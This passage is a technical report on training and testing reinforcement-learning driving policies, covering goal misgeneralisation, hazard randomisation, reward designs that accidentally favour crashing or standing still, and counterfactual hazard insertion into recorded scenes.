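Causal confusion remains a problem in newer planners. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes it to combining the ego vehicle's motion with the camera data too early, which lets the planner plan without using the scene. It proposes processing the two separately before combining them. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes the problem as open.

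Reinforcement learning offers some protection because a policy that relies on a misleading cue loses reward during training, but this applies only to inputs that affect the reward. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* tested this with stop lines, which its policies could observe but were not penalized for crossing. In 63 constructed scenarios, a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line would have collided if both had held a constant speed. Hiding the stop lines changed which vehicle yielded in only one scenario. No collisions occurred with or without the stop lines visible, so a collision count could not have shown that the input went unused.

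### When the policy pursues the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level and was the only source of reward. When they then moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past it to the end of the level.

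They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in the new situation, but it behaves as if it were maximising a different reward and scores poorly on the intended one. The coin was visible throughout training, and the agent did not ignore it completely, since it missed the moved coin less often than an agent that could not see the coin would have.

By this definition, Sharaf's seventh failure might also count as goal misgeneralisation, since a policy that drives steadily through a parked car acts as if its only goal were to hold a speed. The definition concerns behaviour, while the constant-input explanation concerns what training did to the weights. Watching the car drive can't settle which explanation is right, but other checks can:

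| Fault | Example | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The input is missing | Sharaf's third failure | Adding a car ahead leaves every input unchanged, and so also the policy's action probabilities |
| The input never varied | Sharaf's seventh failure | The input's minimum and maximum over all of training are equal |
| A correlated cue replaces the input | The brake light | The input did vary, but the action follows the cue when a tester changes the two separately |
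| The policy pursues the wrong goal | CoinRun | The agent responds sensibly to obstacles but keeps heading for the old location when the goal moves |

The minimum and maximum of each input are the easiest of these to record, and in Sharaf's seventh failure they would have exposed the fault before any test drive. A developer who saved the starting weights could also confirm that the closing-speed weights had not changed during training. Neither check is enough for larger planners that use cameras. Some of these planners detect an obstacle and still do not react to it.

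### Putting a hazard in every episode

Sharaf addressed the constant inputs with hazard randomisation. At the start of each training episode, the simulator places one of the scene's real vehicles in the ego vehicle's path, at a random distance (55 to 80 m in the final version). Half of these vehicles are stationary, and the rest move at a random speed of up to 8 m/s. The closing-speed input now starts each episode between 1.22 and 2.02 instead of at 0, and the gap input falls as the ego vehicle approaches. The weights of both inputs therefore receive gradients that depend on the outcome of the encounter.

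Sharaf needed several attempts to set the hazard distances. At first, hazards appeared 40 to 90 m away, and the policy could brake at only 2 m/s² and detect vehicles only within 50 m. Stopping from 20.2 m/s took 102 m, so most episodes ended in a crash that no policy could have avoided. Sharaf doubled the braking limit, which cut the stopping distance to 51 m, and extended the sensing range to 80 m. The next range, 60 to 140 m, placed some hazards too far away for a slow policy to reach before the episode ended.

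Even the final range leaves little room to avoid a collision at its near end, 55 m. If that distance is measured between the centres of the two vehicles, which are 4.7 m long, a stationary car there is slightly too close to avoid. By the present author's estimate, this affects only about 2 percent of episodes.

The final policy stopped behind a parked car, but hazard randomisation alone may not have been sufficient to produce this. Sharaf also changed the reward and the braking limit, and two intermediate versions trained with hazards still drove into the parked car. The derivation is better evidence that the input had to vary during training, because changing the reward cannot produce a gradient for the weights on an input that is always 0.

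Hazard randomisation also leaves gaps in training. Every hazard was in the lane from the first step, so training never included a car merging mid-episode. When one merged 15 m ahead, the policy braked too late and clipped it. Clear roads became rare too. The policy never drove at its target speed of 10 m/s with nothing ahead, because by the time the ego vehicle has slowed to that speed, even the fastest hazard from the far end of the range is only about 62 m ahead (calculated for this report). Leaving the hazard out of some episodes would fill that gap.

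### How often the hazard has to appear

Sharaf put a hazard in every episode, but studies of goal misgeneralisation suggest that a smaller share can be enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20 percent of the level also collected coins placed anywhere else.

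*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why there is a threshold. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and the wrong goal call for different behaviour in 1 percent of training levels. A policy that follows the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return can therefore end with this policy.

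In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese or for chests to open. When training levels were drawn at random, the goals had to differ in about 10 percent of them for two of the three tasks, and in about 1 percent for the third. These figures come from small grid worlds, so a developer can't use them to decide how many driving episodes need a stalled car. But they show that a few such episodes may not be enough, even when the average return looks good.

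A developer can lower the threshold by training more often on levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. In the task where the cheese is usually in a corner, every such method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried worked when 1 percent of levels separated the two goals. Methods that only repeat existing levels cannot help if no level separates the goals. A method that also edited levels still worked in that case, as long as its edits could move the cheese away from the corner. The equivalent in driving is adding a stalled car to scenes that contain none.

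### What self-play supplies and what it leaves out

In self-play, the other vehicles are copies of the policy, so conflicts arise without anyone scripting them. Early in training, the copies drive almost at random and often crash. *TerraZero* (2026) describes an automatic curriculum in which the traffic becomes more competent and the interactions harder as the policy improves. Xiong and colleagues value self-play partly because it produces collisions, near misses and recoveries that recordings of human driving seldom contain. A gap input is very unlikely to stay constant in such traffic.

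Self-play produces only road users that the policy controls. Xiong and colleagues add pedestrians, cyclists and stationary obstacles to their simulator by separate rules, but still list limited exposure to pedestrians and cyclists as a weakness. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes a similar arrangement. Each training area is 200 m square and starts with 32 vehicles, a tenth of them parked at the roadside. The simulator then adds up to 48 more stationary vehicles near the side of the road, along with pedestrians who follow fixed paths.

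Encountering a car stopped in the middle of a lane is different from encountering one parked at the side. Crashes between copies of the policy could leave stopped cars in the lane, but the simulator that Distelzweig and colleagues used removes vehicles once they collide, so the traffic behind never has to stop for a wreck.

Self-play can also leave a policy weak in situations that occur in training, but rarely. The policy in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* reached 99.8 percent of its goals in 10,000 unseen scenes and collided in 0.44 percent of them. Only 1.86 percent of training goals lay behind the vehicle. When the goals in 13 scenes were moved there, the success rate fell from 100 to 53.5 percent. Another 15 minutes of training on those scenes brought it back to 100 percent, but the policy was tested on the same 13 scenes, so this doesn't show whether the skill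 carries over to others.

Self-play training also lacks human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. Distelzweig and colleagues' simpler self-play policy rarely collided when driving among its own copies, but it caused the most collisions among replayed human drivers, although log replay may explain part of that.

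Asymmetric self-play replaces some of the chance in self-play with deliberate search. A second policy acts as a teacher and proposes scenarios that are difficult but solvable. *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) credits this method with making policies more robust in rare situations. Requiring scenarios to be solvable would have excluded most of Sharaf's first hazards. The teacher can propose only what the simulator allows it to place, so developers still have to make stalled cars available to it.

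## Rewards that favour hitting the obstacle

A policy trained with a stalled car in every episode can learn what the gap to that car means, but whether it brakes depends on the reward. Four of the ten failures in *Multi-Agent RL for Autonomous Driving in Waymax* came from how the reward was written or how it interacted with episode length. With such a fault, a policy can respond accurately to the gap and still drive into the car.

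### High returns on an empty road

Average returns are comparable only between policies that faced the same traffic. Sharaf's final reward gives up to 20 points a step for driving at the safe speed. The present author calculated the return under this reward, on a clear road, for a policy that ignores other vehicles, brakes to 10 m/s and stays there. Braking from 20.2 to 10 m/s takes about 25 steps and earns only about 137 points, because the car is far above the safe speed for most of that time. The remaining 55 or so steps earn 20 points each, or about 1,090, for a total of roughly 1,230.

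With a stalled car 75 m ahead, the same policy crashes after 5.7 seconds. It has earned about 530 points by then, and the 200-point collision penalty reduces that to about 330.

| Policy | Road | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores other vehicles | Clear | about 1,230 |
| Ignores other vehicles | Stalled car 75 m ahead | about 330 |
| Sharaf's final policy | Hazard 55 to 80 m ahead in every episode | 941 (average of the last ten episodes) |

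A developer who compared the first and last rows would choose the policy that can't see. If the developer added hazards halfway through training, the return would drop, and they might conclude that the change had done harm. The return is informative when conditions stay the same. It rose from about 460 to 941 over Sharaf's final run, in which every episode contained a hazard. To compare two policies by return, a developer has to run both on the same episodes.

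### Accelerating through the obstacle

The last failure on Sharaf's list is the clearest case of a reward that favoured a crash. When Sharaf queried the policy at a speed of 9 m/s and a gap of 9 m, it gave accelerating a probability of 0.94. At the time, the reward subtracted a penalty for every step in which the ego vehicle overlapped another vehicle. The simulator lets one car drive straight through another, and if both are 4.7 m long, they overlap for 9.4 m of travel. That takes about 10 steps at 9 m/s and about 5 at 20 m/s, so the faster car receives about half the total penalty.

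The policy could not get from 9 to 20 m/s in that distance, since its maximum acceleration was 2 m/s². Accelerating therefore reduced its total penalty only a little compared with holding its speed, but a great deal compared with braking. The table, calculated for this report, shows the case of a parked car 9 m ahead (measured between the vehicles' centres) with 30 steps left. It uses a penalty of 50 per step, the figure Sharaf gives for an earlier version.

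| Action from 9 m/s | Steps in contact | Total, penalty of 50 per step | Total, one-time penalty of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | about 9 | −450 | −200 |
| Hold speed | about 10 | −500 | −200 |
| Brake to a standstill | about 25 | −1,250 | −200 |

Stopping from 9 m/s takes 10.1 m, but contact with the parked car begins after 4.3 m. A car that brakes therefore stops inside the parked car and is penalised at every remaining step.

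Driving through the obstacle is the best option under the written reward only when the car is already too close to stop, although Sharaf describes it as the correct optimum. A car that starts braking from 9 m/s at a gap of 15 m never touches the obstacle and gets no penalty, so stopping in time was still the best policy overall. PPO had trouble learning to do this because a policy that is still learning to brake will often brake late, and braking slightly too late was penalised more than not braking. A car that starts braking at 14 m touches the obstacle after about 16 steps and stays in contact for the other 14, for a penalty of 700 points, compared with about 500 for driving straight through.

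Raising a per-step penalty may not help much. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars. The arm could pass through the pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. It could not observe them and had to learn their usual positions by trial and error. Hao then tested it on pillars with a radius of 55 mm instead of the 30 mm used in training. With the original penalty, the arm reached the target without a collision in 9.5 percent of episodes. A penalty 25 times larger gave 8.8 percent, and one 50 times larger gave 18 percent.

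A collision penalty is the same at every distance outside the pillar, so the arm had learned to pass within about 10 mm of the surface. When Hao added a penalty for coming within 80 mm, the clearance grew to 48 mm, the success rate on the larger pillars rose to 89.4 percent, and the path became about 19 percent longer. Sharaf's braking envelope similarly reduces the reward before contact if the car approaches too fast. A driving policy that observes the gap has an easier task than Hao's arm, so the exact percentages do not apply to it.

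### Ending the episode at the first contact

Sharaf replaced the per-step penalty with a single penalty of 200 and ended the episode at the first contact, so a crash also forfeits all later reward. With 30 steps left, a car that stops in time can still earn up to 600 points, so a crash lowers the return by up to 800. Braking too late no longer scores worse than not braking, because it delays the crash by a few steps, each of which earns some reward. The return therefore improves as the policy learns to brake earlier.

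A fixed penalty still gives the policy little reason to slow down once a crash is unavoidable. In the example above, the braking car hits the obstacle at 6.8 m/s and the accelerating one at 9.9 m/s, and both lose 200 points. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) makes the terminal penalty rise steadily with speed, from half its maximum just above a standstill to the full amount at top speed. *CRAFT* (2026) also penalises faster impacts more, and counts only the first contact. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, the penalty doubles between 0 and 10 m/s, and a collision ends the run only for vehicles whose randomly drawn penalty weight is at least 0.5.

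Ending the episode at a crash discourages crashing only if the car would gain reward by continuing. Suppose Sharaf had turned the same speed reward into a penalty by subtracting 20 points from every step. In episodes of fixed length this would change nothing, because every policy would lose the same 1,600 points. But if a crash ends the episode, crashing can become the better choice. A car that stays 1 m/s away from the safe speed would lose about 4.9 points per step, so with more than 41 steps left it would lose less by crashing at once and taking the 200-point penalty. At 4 m/s away, a common error early in training, it would lose less by crashing with as few as 14 steps left.

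Researchers knew of this problem well before the current driving simulators. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for it with two tasks in which an agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the other, so it should end the episode immediately. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) recommends either a penalty for ending early or a bonus for every step survived. Hao may have had the same problem. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the arm without the proximity cost collided in 100 percent of training episodes. Hao does not give a cause, but the reward was mostly negative because it subtracted the distance to the target and a fixed cost at every step.

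The same arithmetic can make a driving policy hit an obstacle instead of waiting behind it. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car blocked by a stationary object. If the reward function penalises every step without progress, a long enough wait loses more reward than a collision. They therefore apply no penalty when an episode runs out of time. Their reward function, which also ranks objectives and penalises risky proximity, lowered collision rates at intersections without traffic lights by an average of 21 percent compared with earlier ones.

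*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) limits the problem by multiplying the progress reward by driving-quality factors that stay above zero. Poor driving therefore reduces this reward but does not make it negative, although near-misses incur separate penalties. A collision replaces the whole return for a 3.2-second stretch with −5 and removes any credit for what would have followed. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has no collision penalty, so that the car does not give obstacles too wide a berth. It relies on the loss of future reward to discourage collisions.

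A simulator can also leave a crashed vehicle on the road, as in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), where a vehicle stops where it collides and becomes a stationary obstacle for the others. This supplies the stopped cars that self-play lacks when a simulator removes vehicles after a crash. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* describes stopping the vehicle as the closest of its three options to a real collision, but notes that this makes training harder because other vehicles must learn to drive around it.

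### Running out the clock

The ninth failure on Sharaf's list involved a policy that slowed to about 9 m/s and then crept into the stalled car. At that stage, Sharaf was placing hazards 60 to 140 m ahead. Braking from 20.2 to 9 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds and covers

(20.2² − 9²) / (2 · 4) ≈ 41 m

In the remaining 5.2 seconds, the car covers another 47 m at 9 m/s, for a total of about 88 m. Allowing for the length of the vehicles, it cannot hit a stationary car that starts more than about 92 m away. If Sharaf drew distances evenly from the range, about 60 percent of them were longer than that. A moving hazard would have been even harder to reach.

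In those episodes, slowing down and stopping both avoided a collision, and the speed reward differed little between them. A car that slows to 9 m/s for a stalled car 100 m ahead is still 12 m away when the episode ends, and the safe speed drops below 9 m/s only in about the last second. The policy therefore had little reason to learn to stop for a distant car, and slowing to 9 m/s also kept the collision rate near zero.

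Sharaf moved the hazards to between 55 and 80 m. At 9 m/s, the car reaches a stationary vehicle 80 m away after about 6.6 seconds, so it has to stop or crash before the episode ends. Longer episodes would have a similar effect. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* trains its policies in episodes of 20 to 40 seconds. When time runs out, the training software adds the value network's estimate of the return that would have followed. A car heading for an obstacle at the cut-off can then receive a low score, provided the value network has learned from other episodes what happens next.

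### Outrunning traffic and impossible braking

The policy that accelerated to 25 m/s and outran the traffic had trained with a penalty of 50 for each step in contact. Sharaf explains that PPO could not move from outrunning the traffic to following it because every policy in between braked clumsily and collided. Changing the penalty during training solved the problem at first. Later, the terminal penalty and a stricter speed reward made those changes unnecessary.

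The stricter reward measures speed errors against a scale of 4 m/s. If the final formula used the target speed of 10 m/s as its scale, a car travelling at 25 m/s would still earn 1.9 points per step, or about 150 over an episode. With a scale of 4 m/s, it earns almost nothing. The difference is larger near an obstacle. A car travelling at 9 m/s where the safe speed is 3 m/s would earn 9.3 of the 20 points with a scale of 10 m/s, but earns 1.9 with a scale of 4 m/s.

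The fifth failure occurred because the safe speed fell faster than the car could brake. Sharaf first set the safe speed to 0.6 · (gap − 5). When a car approaches a stationary vehicle at speed v, the gap shrinks by v metres per second, so this safe speed falls by 0.6v per second. At 10 m/s, keeping up requires braking at 6 m/s², three times the 2 m/s² limit at the time. The square-root formula that replaced it requires braking at 3 m/s² at any speed, which is within the later limit of 4 m/s².

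Sharaf adds that the old formula's stopping point, 5 m from the lead vehicle, lay inside that vehicle, but two cars of the stated 4.7 m length would be 0.3 m apart if their centres were 5 m apart. It is also unclear how many collisions this reward caused, because the policy was in contact for 15 percent of steps, the same figure that Sharaf later traced to replayed cars hitting it from behind.

### How much risk a reward allows

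Sharaf found these faults by training policies and watching them drive. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed checks that need no training. For published driving rewards, they compared the estimated return of a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with that of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions described in enough detail for the comparison gave the crash the higher return.

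The appendix to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* shows how easily a reward can favour hitting the obstacle. One of the seven reward functions gave a car up to 5 points per 0.1 s for its speed and deducted 10 for a collision. A car driving at 5 m/s regained those 10 points in 0.2 s, while a parked car lost 0.1 points per step.

A reward can pass this check and still allow far too much risk. To measure how much, Knox and colleagues use the indifference point, the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

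G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

In their example, a crash returns −10, staying parked −5 and success 10. Solving −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p) gives p = 0.25, or one successful trip for every three crashes. Each crash happens halfway, so with trips of 1 km the car drives

(0.25 / 0.75 + 0.5) · 1 km ≈ 0.83 km

per crash. Any policy that drives further than that between crashes scores better than one that stays parked.

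Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving if the policy crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, based on US crash data and a 37-fold increase in risk from alcohol, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. Knox and colleagues exempt one of the nine from real-world standards because it was presented as a racing game.

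Matching the crash rate of human drivers would take a very large crash penalty. Suppose trips are 1 km long, success returns 10 and staying parked returns 0. With a crash penalty of 50, a policy that crashes once every 5.5 km scores as well as one that stays parked. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites a US average of about 800,000 km per police-reported crash. Matching that would take a penalty of about 8 million.

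Sharaf's final reward also fails this test. The present author estimates that a car that stops on a clear road and stays there earns about 280 points, against 1,230 for a successful episode covering 93 m. The indifference point is less than 100 m per crash. The reward was good enough to teach a policy to brake, because braking in time earns much more than crashing, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the policy is safe enough to drive.

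### Penalties that stop the car from moving

Knox and colleagues discuss an objection to demanding this much safety. If the penalty for collisions is large enough, a policy that still drives badly will correctly learn not to drive, and will never get the practice it needs to improve. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* explains how this happens in PPO. A car that acts at random is far more likely to hit something than to reach its goal, so most of the advantages are negative, and training makes accelerating less likely until the car stays still. The paper suggests more random exploration, or removing vehicles when they collide instead of penalizing them.

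*DriveMind* (2025) compares its method with two extreme cases, in which the reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Both tend towards standing still. A parked car already gets the best possible return under such a reward, so better training would not help. Rewards for other things can cause the same problem. Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy with an older reward that added up separate terms for speed, position and heading. With larger training batches, the policy got stuck on many routes without driving, because a stationary car still scored well on position and heading. With smaller batches, policies sometimes learned to wait at green lights for the next red one, because they received a reward for standing still at red.

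Knox and colleagues reply that the reward used to judge a policy need not be the one that trains it from the start. A developer can begin with a competent policy, or start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. *MILER* (2026) similarly raises its penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving over the first 2 percent of training, so that the car does not learn to stay still. These methods answer the objection about practice, but the final penalty must still be large enough to reflect an acceptable level of risk.

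Recent rewards can still rank a crash above staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues give up to 100 points for completing a route, end the episode at a collision and subtract just 1 point for it. They keep the penalty small so that the policy doesn't learn to stay parked. By the test from 2021, a crash halfway returns 49 points and a parked car 0. The design still trains well. On one set of routes in the CARLA simulator, it reached a driving score of 38 with the larger batches, compared with 2 for the older reward. After training on 300 million samples, it reached 64.

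A policy in training mostly has to choose between ways of driving, and finishing the route earns twice as much reward as crashing halfway. The comparison with a parked car matters when a developer decides whether the policy should drive at all. A low crash penalty can also affect how the policy drives, if going faster earns enough reward. In *BXRL* (2026), a PPO agent on a simulated highway first learned to slow down and keep right, which raised its survival measure from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to speed up and collided more often, because the extra speed added more reward than the collisions took away.

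### Comparing a reward with human judgement

More recent work turns the comparison of crashing, parking and succeeding into a score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of outcomes with the ranking implied by their returns. If there are no ties, it is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

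where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q the number that they put in opposite orders. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

In one example, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Someone who would rather leave the car parked disagrees with the reward's ranking of one of the six pairs of outcomes, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. The coefficient does not reflect how serious a disagreement is, and this one is over whether to accept a 10 percent chance of a crash. Developers should therefore look at the individual pairs as well as the coefficient.

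The coefficient has helped people design rewards in small trials outside driving. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft landing. Agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on the target in 63 percent of attempts if the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and in 20 percent if not. The groups had six and five members, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

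A ranking also covers only the outcomes that someone thought to include. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* penalised vehicles for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. One policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations inspected. For cases like this, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the observed drive just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the bad drive earns more, the reward is at fault. This test requires someone to have seen the bad behaviour first, and a policy may never show it in ordinary traffic.

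## Inserting a hazard into a recorded scene

A policy may never show a fault in ordinary traffic, but a tester can add a hazard, as Sharaf did with a parked car. To interpret a crash, the tester has to know whether the policy could have avoided it and how the policy would have driven without the parked car.

### What counts as a counterfactual edit

A counterfactual scenario edit changes one element of a recorded scene and holds the rest fixed. Let w stand for everything the simulator needs to run the scene: the map, each vehicle's starting position and speed, and the recording or rule that moves the traffic. If G is the simulator and π the policy, then

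original run = G(w, π)

edited run = G(w′, π)

where w′ differs from w in one element. The effect of the edit is the difference between the two runs. "Held fixed" applies to the starting conditions and the rules, so if an IDM vehicle brakes behind the new obstacle, that is a consequence of the edit and not a second edit. A policy that draws its actions at random can also differ between two runs by luck. The tester then has to average over many runs or make the policy always take its most probable action.

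In causal theory, a "counterfactual" is what would have happened in a particular case that has already been observed. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe the standard method: infer the state of the world from the whole recording, change the action, and run the same world forward. They found that video world models skip the first step. Such a model receives only the opening of a recording, so it may leave out a car that later came out of a side street, and it produces a plausible future rather than the future of that drive. A simulator such as Waymax has the recorded positions of all the vehicles, so most of the first step is already done. But the simulator still has to fill in how those drivers would have reacted to a parked car, because the recording can't show that.

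Several other tests resemble editing a recorded scene. In a synthetic scenario, the tester builds the road, traffic and hazard from scratch, so there is no recorded original to compare with. Random noise, like that added to the planners' observations in *REINS*, changes many values slightly. A good policy should drive much as before despite the noise, whereas a parked car in its lane should make it drive differently. An adversarial attack, like that of Ghazal and colleagues, searches for changes that make a particular policy crash, so the hazard depends on the policy. A tester who fixes the edit in advance can compare several policies on the same hazard.

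In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use an optimiser to search for the smallest change to a scene that meets a written specification, such as a car cutting in at a short gap. The optimiser plans the attacking car's path against the ego vehicle's original motion and only then works out the ego vehicle's response. In one example, they let the attacking car adapt to that response instead. It chased the ego vehicle, cut in and braked to a standstill, which would have caused a collision, although the specification required only an unsafe gap.

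Testers insert hazards because recordings contain few of them. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) replayed 33,648 Waymo recordings to look for road users who emerge from behind an obstruction into the ego vehicle's path. They found three suitable conflicts, while inserting vehicles into the same recordings produced 13,572 valid tests. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) collected 51 recorded scenes in which the rule-based planner PDM scored below 60 percent. The simulation was at fault in 20 of them, for example because the ego vehicle started too close to an obstacle. In eight more, the IDM traffic drove unrealistically, such as by running a red light.

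### Building the edit

The tester first needs a scene with room for the hazard. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) selects scenes where the ego vehicle is moving forward with nothing ahead of it, and places a new vehicle far ahead in the same lane.

Sharaf takes a vehicle already in the scene and pins it to the ego vehicle's path at a chosen distance, measured along the path so that the vehicle stays in the lane on a bend. The tester has to set the vehicle's speed as well as its position because the policy receives both. If a pinned car kept its recorded speed of 15 m/s, an ego vehicle approaching at 20.2 m/s would observe a closing speed of 5.2 m/s instead of 20.2 m/s. Moving the vehicle also removes it from its recorded place, which is a second change to the scene. A run with that vehicle deleted would show whether its absence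 matters.

Pinning works because Sharaf's policy doesn't steer, so its path is known in advance. For planners that steer, Ma and colleagues use a reference vehicle that follows the recorded route and reacts to the recorded traffic but not to the hazard. They time the hazard to meet this vehicle at a set point, and can vary how long the hazard is visible beforehand.

The hazard can be stationary, move on a fixed timetable, or start moving when the ego vehicle comes near enough to trigger it. A hazard on a fixed timetable moves the same way for every policy, but a slow policy may arrive after it has gone. A trigger makes an encounter more likely, but the hazard then starts moving at different times for different policies. Hallgarten and colleagues use triggers for pedestrians who step into the road, so that the planner always has a chance to react.

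The tester must also decide how the other traffic behaves. Replayed vehicles can't yield to a hazard that was not there when they were recorded. In 124 of 644 closed-loop tests by Ma and colleagues, the inserted road user touched a replayed one. Excluding those tests did not change the main trends for pedestrians and cyclists. IDM traffic avoids many such contacts, but it may make a test too easy because it gives way readily. For lane changes, Hallgarten and colleagues therefore add assertive drivers, who react only once the ego vehicle has fully entered their lane.

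The tester should record whether the vehicles touched and the speed at contact, which distinguishes a policy that braked too late from one that never braked. If the policy stops in time, the tester should record the remaining gap. Sharaf's final policy stopped 10.9 m behind the parked car. If that distance is between the centres of two 4.7 m cars, about 6 m remained between the bumpers.

The ego vehicle's speed over the whole run can also show that a policy avoided the hazard by luck. In 29 of the cyclist scenes, Ma and colleagues found that LatentDriver, a learned planner, avoided a collision when the cyclist became visible one second before the meeting point but collided when the cyclist became visible three seconds before it. LatentDriver was typically about a second ahead of the reference vehicle in the one-second tests, so it had probably passed before the cyclist arrived. In the three-second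 tests, its median peak braking was zero. A tester who ran only the one-second version and counted collisions would have recorded all 29 scenes as successful reactions.

### Checking that the crash is avoidable

An edit is a fair test only if the ego vehicle would hit the hazard without reacting and can avoid it by reacting. The tester can check the first condition by replaying the original motion against the hazard. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, do the equivalent for edited camera images. For a stationary obstacle and a car that can only brake, the second condition depends on the stopping distance. A car travelling at speed v and braking steadily at a needs

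d = v² / (2a)

From Sharaf's starting speed of 20.2 m/s, this gives 51 m at 4 m/s² and 102 m at 2 m/s². A delayed reaction adds about 2 m for every 0.1 s. The room available depends on where the hazard is and how far the policy can detect it. With distances measured between vehicle centres, a car that starts braking when it detects the obstacle can stop in time only if

min(placement, sensing range) − 4.7 m ≥ v² / (2a)

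Sharaf's eighth failure came from ignoring this condition when first placing hazards. The table covers the easiest stationary hazard in that first range, 90 m ahead, on the assumption that the ego vehicle holds 20.2 m/s until it detects the hazard and then brakes fully. The top row has Sharaf's original settings.

| Braking limit | Sensing range | Room to brake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 50 m | 45.3 m | Hits at 15.1 m/s |
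| 2 m/s² | 80 m | 75.3 m | Hits at 10.3 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 45.3 m | Hits at 6.8 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 80 m | 75.3 m | Stops with 24 m to spare |

Neither a longer sensing range nor stronger brakes would have been enough alone. At the lower braking limit, even a policy that braked fully from the first step, before detecting anything, would have hit the car at 8.2 m/s. The ego vehicle needs less room to avoid a moving hazard because it only has to slow to the hazard's speed. Behind a vehicle travelling steadily at 8 m/s, 37 m is enough even with braking limited to 2 m/s². This may be why Sharaf describes most, but not all, of the training episodes as unavoidable crashes.

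Unavoidable crashes make a good policy look bad in testing, and they also distort training. Under the per-step contact penalty Sharaf used at the time, braking lowered the return in the episodes meant to train the policy to brake.

The check for whether a crash was avoidable has to use the limits of the vehicle under test. Ghazal and colleagues assume braking at 6.5 m/s² and add a margin of 1.5 m, which gives a stopping distance of 33 m from 20.2 m/s. Their rule would count a crash with 40 m of clear road as avoidable, although Sharaf's car needs 51 m to stop.

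If the policy can steer, stopping distance alone cannot show that a collision was unavoidable, because the car might have been able to go around the hazard. Ma and colleagues try up to 1,316 manoeuvres that combine braking, accelerating and swerving. In 484 of their tests, at least one manoeuvre that began when the hazard became visible was safe. In 412 of those 484, a safe manoeuvre still existed 0.3 seconds later, so most of them did not require an instant reaction. The search uses the future motion of every road user, which a planner does not have, so it can show that a safe manoeuvre existed but not that a planner could have been expected to find it.

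Other projects use similar filters. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) discards a scenario if every candidate path ends in a collision. *SaFeR* (2026) trains a network to map the positions of another vehicle from which a collision is unavoidable at given speeds. Such filters can remove useful tests if they consider only what the car can do after the hazard appears. A careful driver slows down before passing a parked van that could hide a pedestrian. Ma and colleagues therefore keep a separate category for crashes that the car could have avoided only by acting earlier.

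### Which comparison supports which conclusion

A single edited run shows what the policy did, but the tester needs a second run to find out why.

| Comparison | What a difference shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained policy, both with the hazard | Training changed how the policy drives | Whether the policy responds to the hazard |
| Trained policy with and without the hazard | The hazard changed how the policy drives | What about the hazard it responds to |
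| Trained policy with the object in its lane and outside it | The object's position matters | Whether it responds to other kinds of obstacle |

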